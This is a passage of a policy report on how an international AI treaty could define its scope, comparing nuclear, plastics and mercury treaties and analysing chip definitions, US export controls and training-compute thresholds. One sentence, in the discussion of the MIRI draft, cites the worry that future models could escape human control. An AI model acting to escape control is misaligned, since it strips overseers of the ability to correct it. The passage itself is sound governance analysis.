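Iraq's agreement also covered the hidden uranium, so the treaty's scope had no legal gap here, and Iraq broke the agreement by not declaring the material. But routine inspections covered only the sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret site. When it tried to do so in North Korea in 1993, the government refused.

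Baker writes that Iraq's near success pushed policymakers to strengthen the system greatly. The main result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its existing agreement and which extends reporting across the fuel cycle. A government that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, exports of sensitive equipment, some kinds of waste, and its plans for the next ten years. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site and name the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site for another visit, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.

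Even this protocol depends on lists. Two annexes name the kinds of manufacturing and equipment governments must report. If the rule had covered "everything related to nuclear fuel", a maker of strong steel tubes could not have known whether to file a report.

Baker finds no known major failure in states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though he notes that every such programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and nobody can count violations that remain secret. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran signed in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2021. Even under the protocol, inspectors searching for secret sites rely partly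 on tips from national intelligence agencies.

Baker advises starting with a limited AI inspection system whose legal powers allow it to grow quickly once governments want more. Nuclear safeguards developed that way, from covering only research reactors to covering all nuclear facilities in a country. He rightly limits the comparison to training on large numbers of specialised chips. Accounting works for uranium because an atom that leaves one store must be somewhere else, and the same is true of a chip. But a thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place, so the stock will still look complete.

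### Plastics and the start of the lifecycle

Governments agreed that a plastics treaty should cover the full lifecycle before they agreed on what that meant. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly asked for a binding agreement that addresses the full life cycle of plastic, "including its production, design, and disposal", according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The talks were supposed to take two years, but more than four years later, governments still disagree about whether the treaty should limit production.

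At the plastics treaty talks in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, Panama proposed a path towards a global target for cutting plastic production, and more than 100 countries backed it. A handful of oil-producing countries wanted the treaty to focus on waste, and the rival option in the draft included no production caps. TRT World's *Over 100 nations back plastic treaty limits as talks intensify* described the two sides as far apart on the treaty's "basic scope". The EU's envoy, Anthony Agotha, argued that "we cannot recycle our way out of this crisis". Production is on course to triple by 2050, which supports his argument. Opponents of caps reply that the harm comes from plastic that escapes into the environment, and that a cap would also restrict medical equipment and food packaging, which poorer countries need.

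Supporters and opponents of a production cap can both claim to accept the words "full life cycle". Supporters start the cycle where oil or gas becomes plastic, or even at the well. Opponents can say that better product design already deals with the early stages, or that a treaty can address production by making it cleaner without reducing it. The mandate names production but requires no particular rule for it. Because the negotiators have worked by consensus, a large majority for one reading has not been enough.

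The next attempt, in Geneva in August 2025, also ended without a treaty. The chair resigned, and delegates met for one day in February 2026 to elect officers, without negotiating on substance. The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, then issued an informal text called an "Aid to Negotiations". Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* reports that the text puts brackets around a sentence calling current levels of plastic production and consumption unsustainable. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, takes the brackets as a sign that the sentence will be dropped, though in treaty drafts they usually mean only that governments have not agreed on the wording. She also says that negotiators have weakened, bracketed or removed every provision that would tackle the scale of production. Arkin (2026),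 in an open letter to the chair titled *GAIA Response to the Aid to Negotiations*, similarly complains that the text does not bring governments closer to the ambition of the original mandate.

Heads of delegations met informally in Bangkok at the end of September 2026, without media or outside observers. Fourteen Pacific island states again asked for a treaty on the full lifecycle of plastics, including stronger rules on production, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Cordano said afterwards that a deal was possible at the next formal round in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Jendrischik's *Plastikabkommen* (2026) reported that the production cap was still in dispute in late November.

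An AI treaty could run into the same trouble. Governments might agree to cover AI "throughout its lifecycle" and later find that some meant chips and training runs while others meant products on the market. The countries that dominate the early stages would have the most to lose from limits there, and probably the most power to block them. The five largest producers of raw plastic in 2023 were China, the United States, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. An AI treaty that left out the United States or China would miss most frontier development.

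### Mercury, a lifecycle treaty with lists

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, in force since 2017, covers mercury from the mine through trade, factories and products to storage and waste. It is named after a Japanese city where a chemical factory's waste water poisoned thousands of people. The convention limits production by banning new mercury mines and requiring existing ones to close within 15 years of it taking effect in their country.

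The drafters needed lists for most of the later stages. One annex names products, such as thermometers and most mercury batteries, with dates after which nobody may make or trade them. Another names industrial processes, and a third names five kinds of plant whose emissions governments must control, including coal-fired power stations and cement works. Without these lists, a battery maker would know the treaty covered its product but not when to stop making it.

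Gold mining has no such deadline. Small-scale miners use mercury to bind specks of gold and then burn it off, which makes them the world's largest source of mercury emissions. The treaty covers them, but it only requires their governments to reduce this use of mercury and, "where feasible", eliminate it.

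## Naming chips and chip-making equipment

If an AI treaty needs a list for its strictest duties, as the mercury convention does, drafters most often propose putting AI chips on it. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the goods on the nuclear exporters' shared control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the best chips only if it complied with an international AI agency's safeguards. The agreement would start with a registry and a unique number for every advanced chip.

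Inspectors can identify today's AI chips fairly easily. Unlike phone chips, they have large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But designs will change, and Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

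Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. A chip count indicates danger less reliably than a weight of sarin does, because the same thousand chips can train a new model or run an old one. But frontier developers still need the chips. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found far better algorithms or learned to spread training over many small sites.

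Whether chips are hard to replace is less clear. A country that loses its supplier needs years to build its own factories, but developers can make up for missing chips with more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

### Measuring chips and clusters

The usual measure of an AI chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which US export law introduced in 2023 and the MIRI draft also uses. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

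Bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same score, so a seller can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed in another format. The formula leaves out the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

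US officials needed two attempts to get this right. Their first rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and companies complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepted the complaint and replaced the measure with TPP. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

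Scher and colleagues measure chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, whatever hardware provides it, so a newer chip may count as two or more. Their draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing capacity or memory. Governments would have to put every such cluster in a declared facility, under monitoring.

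Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. An internet connection outside a data centre cannot carry 25 gigabits a second. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so two servers in a building would be exactly at the limit of 16 chips, and a third would exceed it.

The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A cluster can exceed this limit while staying under the one for speed. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, is no faster than the H100 at arithmetic but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them would form a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues included memory to stop developers from splitting a forbidden training run among several small clusters. Each cluster would need enough memory for its share of the work, and large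 models need a lot.

The limit of 16 depends on the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and on a lower threshold of 10²², above which a run would need approval. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work on 8-bit numbers and reach half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could break the approval rule in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the banned level.

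One reader objected online that the draft's limit of 16 H100s was far too low. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the reader calculated would take 16 H100s 1,981 years. Since those runs have caused no catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would need around 50 years to reach the frontier even if algorithms became ten times better. The drafters replied that they want to stop runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, not at today's frontier, and that 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time.

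The reader's arithmetic is correct, but 64 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. A tenfold improvement in algorithms is also a small allowance for 50 years, since algorithms have historically improved that much about every two years. Anyone who thinks a limit of 16 chips is too low either disagrees with the 10²⁴ threshold or expects the draft's research ban to work well.

Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect that intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that finding sites with fewer than 100 could become quite difficult. Even so, they say the limit might have to come down to eight.

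### US export controls since 2022

US export law is the main real-world test of a chip list. BIS's first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send certain chips to China, which BIS would normally refuse. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP and exchanged data with other chips at a minimum speed, which *Summary of ECCN Changes* (ArentFox Schiff, 2022) gives as 600 gigabytes a second.

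Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the much faster H100 and called the result the H800. Slower links delay training because chips must wait for each other's results, but good software can hide much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Scher and colleagues estimate that this run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level at which their draft would ban training.

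BIS revised the list in October 2023 because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS dropped the condition about links, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. For weaker chips, it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The density thresholds are meant to catch small chips that a buyer could wire together. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 19. The strictest controls apply to any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600. A lower tier covers chips with a density of at least 3.2 and a TPP of at least 1,600, or a density of at least 1.6 and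 a TPP of at least 2,400. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need an area of about 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times that of the H100, to escape both tiers.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It was just under the limits again.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Export to China, 2022 rule | Export to China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
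| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free until April 2025 |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all. The 2023 rule already had a provision for such cases. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that met the rule's numerical limits but went against its purpose. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting these chips, and BIS could restrict them later.

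#### The diffusion rule

Chips can also reach Chinese companies through other countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that certain allies and small orders were exempt, and that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Most of it was due to apply from 15 May, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

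This decision accidentally left exporters unsure whether another rule still applied. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they still did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips went abroad in the year between the decision and the confirmation. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

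#### The H200 decisions

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The H200 stayed on the control list, but BIS would now consider each application instead of normally refusing. The new policy covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit and seems to have been set to fit existing chips, since the AMD chip that the rule names alongside the H200 has a TPP of about 20,900.

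Under these strict conditions, a maker could ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries in August. Each buyer's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

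Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

#### Renting instead of buying

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended US controls to remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS issued the rule without one, so a court may have to decide whether it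 had the authority to do so.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 758 H100s). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad, if a data centre later starts renting out that much capacity. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence.

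The limit is 47 times as high as the one in the MIRI draft. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, a company that rented 758 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. It could also rent just under the limit from each of several data centres, as long as the data centres did not share work or equipment.

### What carries over to a treaty

The US experience suggests that drafters should avoid limits on single chips. Manufacturers will design chips to fit just under such a limit, and can do so faster than officials can revise it. Nvidia took about a month to respond to the 2022 rule, and BIS took a year to respond to Nvidia. A treaty body would probably be slower still, because US law lets BIS change export rules without advance notice, public comment or China's consent.

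The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by adding up the capacity of a whole cluster. If a manufacturer sells slower chips, an owner is allowed more of them but no more total computing power. BIS's limit for data centres works similarly.

Advance warning is another difficulty. BIS said in 2023 that if it had given companies six months' notice of the first controls, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled parts. Governments would need years to negotiate a treaty, and companies would hear about it long before it took effect. A chip list that covered only future sales could therefore lead buyers to stockpile chips before the treaty began.

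The export controls are poor evidence on whether a treaty would hold, because China never agreed to them. Its companies have good reason to look for ways round the rules, and its government has good reason to help them or to pay for Chinese substitutes. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening. Under a treaty that both governments wanted, each would restrict its own companies, and Chinese chips would count the same as American ones. These arrangements have not been tested under the US controls, which place no limit on American data centres, and nobody has yet tried to inspect a rival's chips.

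### Gaming cards, old chips and mixed uses

Graphics cards for computer games use much the same technology as AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. That put it over the US limit in 2023, and Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody would cross their limit by accident with a few old games consoles, which is true of households. But an internet café with fifty RTX 4090s would have more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, so it would probably count as a covered chip cluster under the draft's wording. They also want governments to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but someone who bought the cards one or two at a time might escape notice.

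Better algorithms would make this worse, because the limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep the same effect, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and the equivalent of two gaming cards after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Chips already sold are a problem for any new list. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it to a declared site, and requires an updated register every 90 days. Officials would treat broken chips as working until someone had certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The problem will eventually ease, because AI chips are typically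 in service for only a few years.

A list also can't separate training chips from inference chips, since most AI chips do both. The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would need some way to check what each cluster is doing. They could learn little from the type of chip. The H20, for example, is slow at the arithmetic of training, but it has more memory than an H100 and can read it faster, which suits it to running models. That also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to produce many answers before the software can score them.

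The November 2026 rule has a similar difficulty. It exempts computing power that a company uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products to show an online shopper. These systems run on the same chips as other AI systems, and a company claims the exemption by filing a form.

### Chip-making equipment

A treaty can also control the machines that make the chips. Making the most advanced processors requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that probably no more than three factories support the process behind most AI chips. These machines are even easier to count than chips, and they aren't consumer products.

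The MIRI draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Members could normally trade chips with one another, with each sale tracked, but selling equipment would require the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that a shipment of chips adds to a country's computing power for a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The drafters worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

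US controls have covered chip-making equipment since 2022. The 2023 revision added machines for making certain chips below 16 nanometres (a label for how advanced the manufacturing process is), apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq. Another round of controls followed in December 2024.

In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones. It had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it used an older kind and printed the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. A treaty that named only EUV machines would not cover such a factory, but adding the older machines would also affect the makers of chips for cars, phones and washing machines.

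Factories that make chips for outside designers may not know what a design is for. The US therefore presumes that certain advanced processors are AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. Since November 2026, many foreign designers have needed US approval to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who do not qualify for the easier of the two kinds of approval.

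Equipment controls also take effect slowly. If all sales of new machines stopped tomorrow, existing factories would keep producing chips for as long as they could get parts and servicing, and the chips already in data centres would be unaffected. The MIRI draft therefore also has inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and would halt production at any factory where they could not do this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions a simpler fallback, banning the production of new AI chips altogether, if monitoring and preventing smuggling both proved infeasible. A ban would forgo any benefits from those chips, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that production had stopped.

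## Naming training runs and training methods

Limits on chips affect everyone who owns them, including people who only want to run old models. Drafters who mainly fear new models can name training runs instead and limit their size in floating-point operations (FLOP). But they need a way to count the operations and a limit that will still make sense in a few years.

### Counting the operations in a run

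Developers and regulators usually estimate the size of a run with a short formula:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. To predict the next token, the computer performs two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight then takes about four more.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can report the total in advance.

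Inspectors can check the formula's answer against the number of operations the chips could have done. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's first run. At their top speed on 16-bit numbers, its H800 chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nearly three times the formula's answer. A gap of this size is normal, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but it limits what an inspector can prove from chip-hours alone. An inspector would probably catch a developer that declared a tenth of the true figure, but might miss one that declared two thirds of it.

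V3 has 671 billion weights, divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of the experts. Hooker (2024) complains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy explains how to count the training compute of such models. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3 if all the weights are counted, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a figure well under the threshold if only the weights active for each token are counted. A treaty could settle this by counting the operations that the chips actually perform. That total includes every expert's training, since each expert learns from the tokens that pass through it.

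A developer could also argue over number formats, claiming that an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as half of one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers does not lower the count.

### What each threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | What counts towards it |
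|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, model tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | A public report before release, and reports of serious incidents to the state | The original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
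| MIRI draft, monitoring level | 10²² | Advance report, written approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only | Each training run |
| MIRI draft, post-training limit | 10²³ | Ban | Each run on an already trained model, including any model older than the agreement |
| MIRI draft, general limit | 10²⁴ | Ban | Each training run |

Exceeding the EU's 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer can try to show that its model does not pose this risk, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as risky because of its abilities or its number of users. In July 2025, Commission guidelines introduced a lower threshold of 10²³, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of models above it that can produce text, speech, images or video normally have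 some basic duties, such as providing technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

Under the same guidelines, if the original developer keeps training a model, the new computation is added to the old and the model keeps its status. Another company that changes the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which very few companies could afford.

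The one-third threshold may be too high. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving V3 further training, mostly reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 in total. Subtracting the estimate for V3 leaves roughly 7 × 10²³ for the extra training, or a fifth of what V3 took, though the difference between two estimates is imprecise. If a different company had done the extra training, it would have turned an ordinary chatbot into one of the best reasoning models of its day without becoming responsible for it under the one-third test.

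California's law took effect in January 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same figure of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, describes the EU's threshold as the most concrete one now in operation.

Both laws let developers train models of any size. The MIRI draft would ban the largest runs, and its thresholds are much lower. Scher and colleagues set the general limit slightly below the size of V3's run because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 methods and want a margin in case methods improve. The lower limit on post-training is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from running those models, but a treaty can try to stop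 large improvements to them.

Above 10²², a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector at the site. Officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its behavior worried them. They could also grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same three numbers but an easier procedure, in which training is approved if the inspectors don't respond within 30 days.

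The MIRI draft sets its compute limits per training run, and it is unclear whether successive runs add up. A developer could train a model with just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, then keep training it in further runs of the same size. Inspectors would no doubt call this a single run, but the draft's wording would support the developer's claim that the runs are separate. The EU and California avoid the problem by adding up the compute from successive runs.

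Other proposals set very different thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals that would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four give numbers, and the thresholds above which they would ban training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One proposal co-written by the campaigner Andrea Miotti starts controls at 10²¹ FLOP, and another starts them at 10²⁵. Nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses.

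### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should be a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what the developer has to do. They accept that computation is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to make a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and new abilities tend to bring danger, but each of these relationships is loose.

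Supporters favor training computation as a measure mainly for practical reasons. It is a single number that is easy to calculate and available before training. A company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or code. It is also hard to cheat, because a developer that uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. A particular test is easier to cheat, because a developer can train a model to do badly on it. The measure also spares small firms, since computation costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

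Heim and Koessler also advise that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does the opposite, setting the threshold for its strictest duty, a ban, lower than either law's threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and they believe a single bad guess could be fatal. Someone who expects the next generation of models to be merely troublesome has good reason to prefer Heim and Koessler's filter, but a test after training comes too late if those models could escape human control.

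### Hooker's objections

Hooker argues that thresholds in their current form are likely to fail, because the link between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Her main evidence is that small models have caught up with larger ones. On one public ranking, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beats the older Falcon, which has 180 billion weights.

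This comparison is less damaging to a FLOP threshold than it looks, because training computation depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of weights. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained the newer model on about 15 trillion, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model has about 22 times fewer weights but took about a fifth of the computation. That is still a large saving within a year, and it supports Hooker's point about change, but a FLOP threshold is much less misleading here than one based on the number of weights.

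Her other objections are harder to answer. Governments have never explained why they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A model with careful safety training counts the same as one without any. A product may combine several models, and no rule specifies whether to add up their computation. Different subjects need very different amounts of computation. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and at least one model had already used six times that much without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total.

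Hooker suggests a threshold that automatically adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, along with an index of several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, since a first filter need not measure risk precisely. An automatic adjustment would suit a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but not the MIRI draft, because a ban whose threshold rose with the size of new models would not halt development.

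### What has happened since 2024

Later models support some of Hooker's argument. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 was still clearly better. OpenAI had found that it gained more by spending on post-training than on a bigger first run. Epoch expected the drop in computation to be temporary, and OpenAI has not published the figures. But if the estimate is right, ranking the two models by training computation would put the weaker one first.

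Reinforcement learning has also weakened Heim and Koessler's case for counting only the first large training run. They recommended this because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. R1's extra training used around a fifth as much compute as V3's training. In July 2025 xAI said that it had used reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4, so counting only the first run might miss about half the total. The EU and California were right to include the rest. Heim and Koessler reasonably worried that every small company that fine-tunes a model would have to report again, but the EU's one-third test addresses this, even if the fraction is too high.

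Computation used after training is harder to cover with any threshold. With the same weights, a model can do far better on hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, or by producing many answers and picking the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements added after the first training run can match the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance and cites a report that it already takes about four times as much computation as training.

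Drafters who want to limit inference would have to decide which computation to count. A model's total inference computation mostly reflects how widely it is used, so a harmless homework helper with a billion users would have a very high total. A limit on the computation spent on a single task would track the danger more closely, but inspectors would have to monitor the model while it runs to enforce it.

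Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on answers written by a stronger one, is the most serious problem for thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It reported that the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on all of them three times, the formula gives only 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than half of the MIRI draft's monitoring level, and sixteen H100s could do it in under four days.

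The EU partly addresses distillation in two ways. It counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Commission can classify a distilled model by its abilities even if it is under 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI draft has no equivalent for such small runs. However, distillation mostly spreads abilities that some larger model already has, so a halt on large runs would still slow the development of new abilities, though it would do little to keep existing ones out of smaller models.

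The evidence since 2024 suggests that the first filter still works reasonably well for finding the companies at the frontier, which still do enormous runs. But it is now a poor way to tell which of two large models is more dangerous, or to show that a small model is safe. A fixed filter will also catch more and more models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10²⁵ FLOP, and of a few others that probably were. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP, and warns that such growth could strain regulators as well as developers.

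### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

If better methods multiply training efficiency by *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve as much as a run of 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP does with today's methods. The last column of the table uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs so far.

| Yearly gain | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after two years | Threshold needed to keep the original effect | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ today |
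|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |

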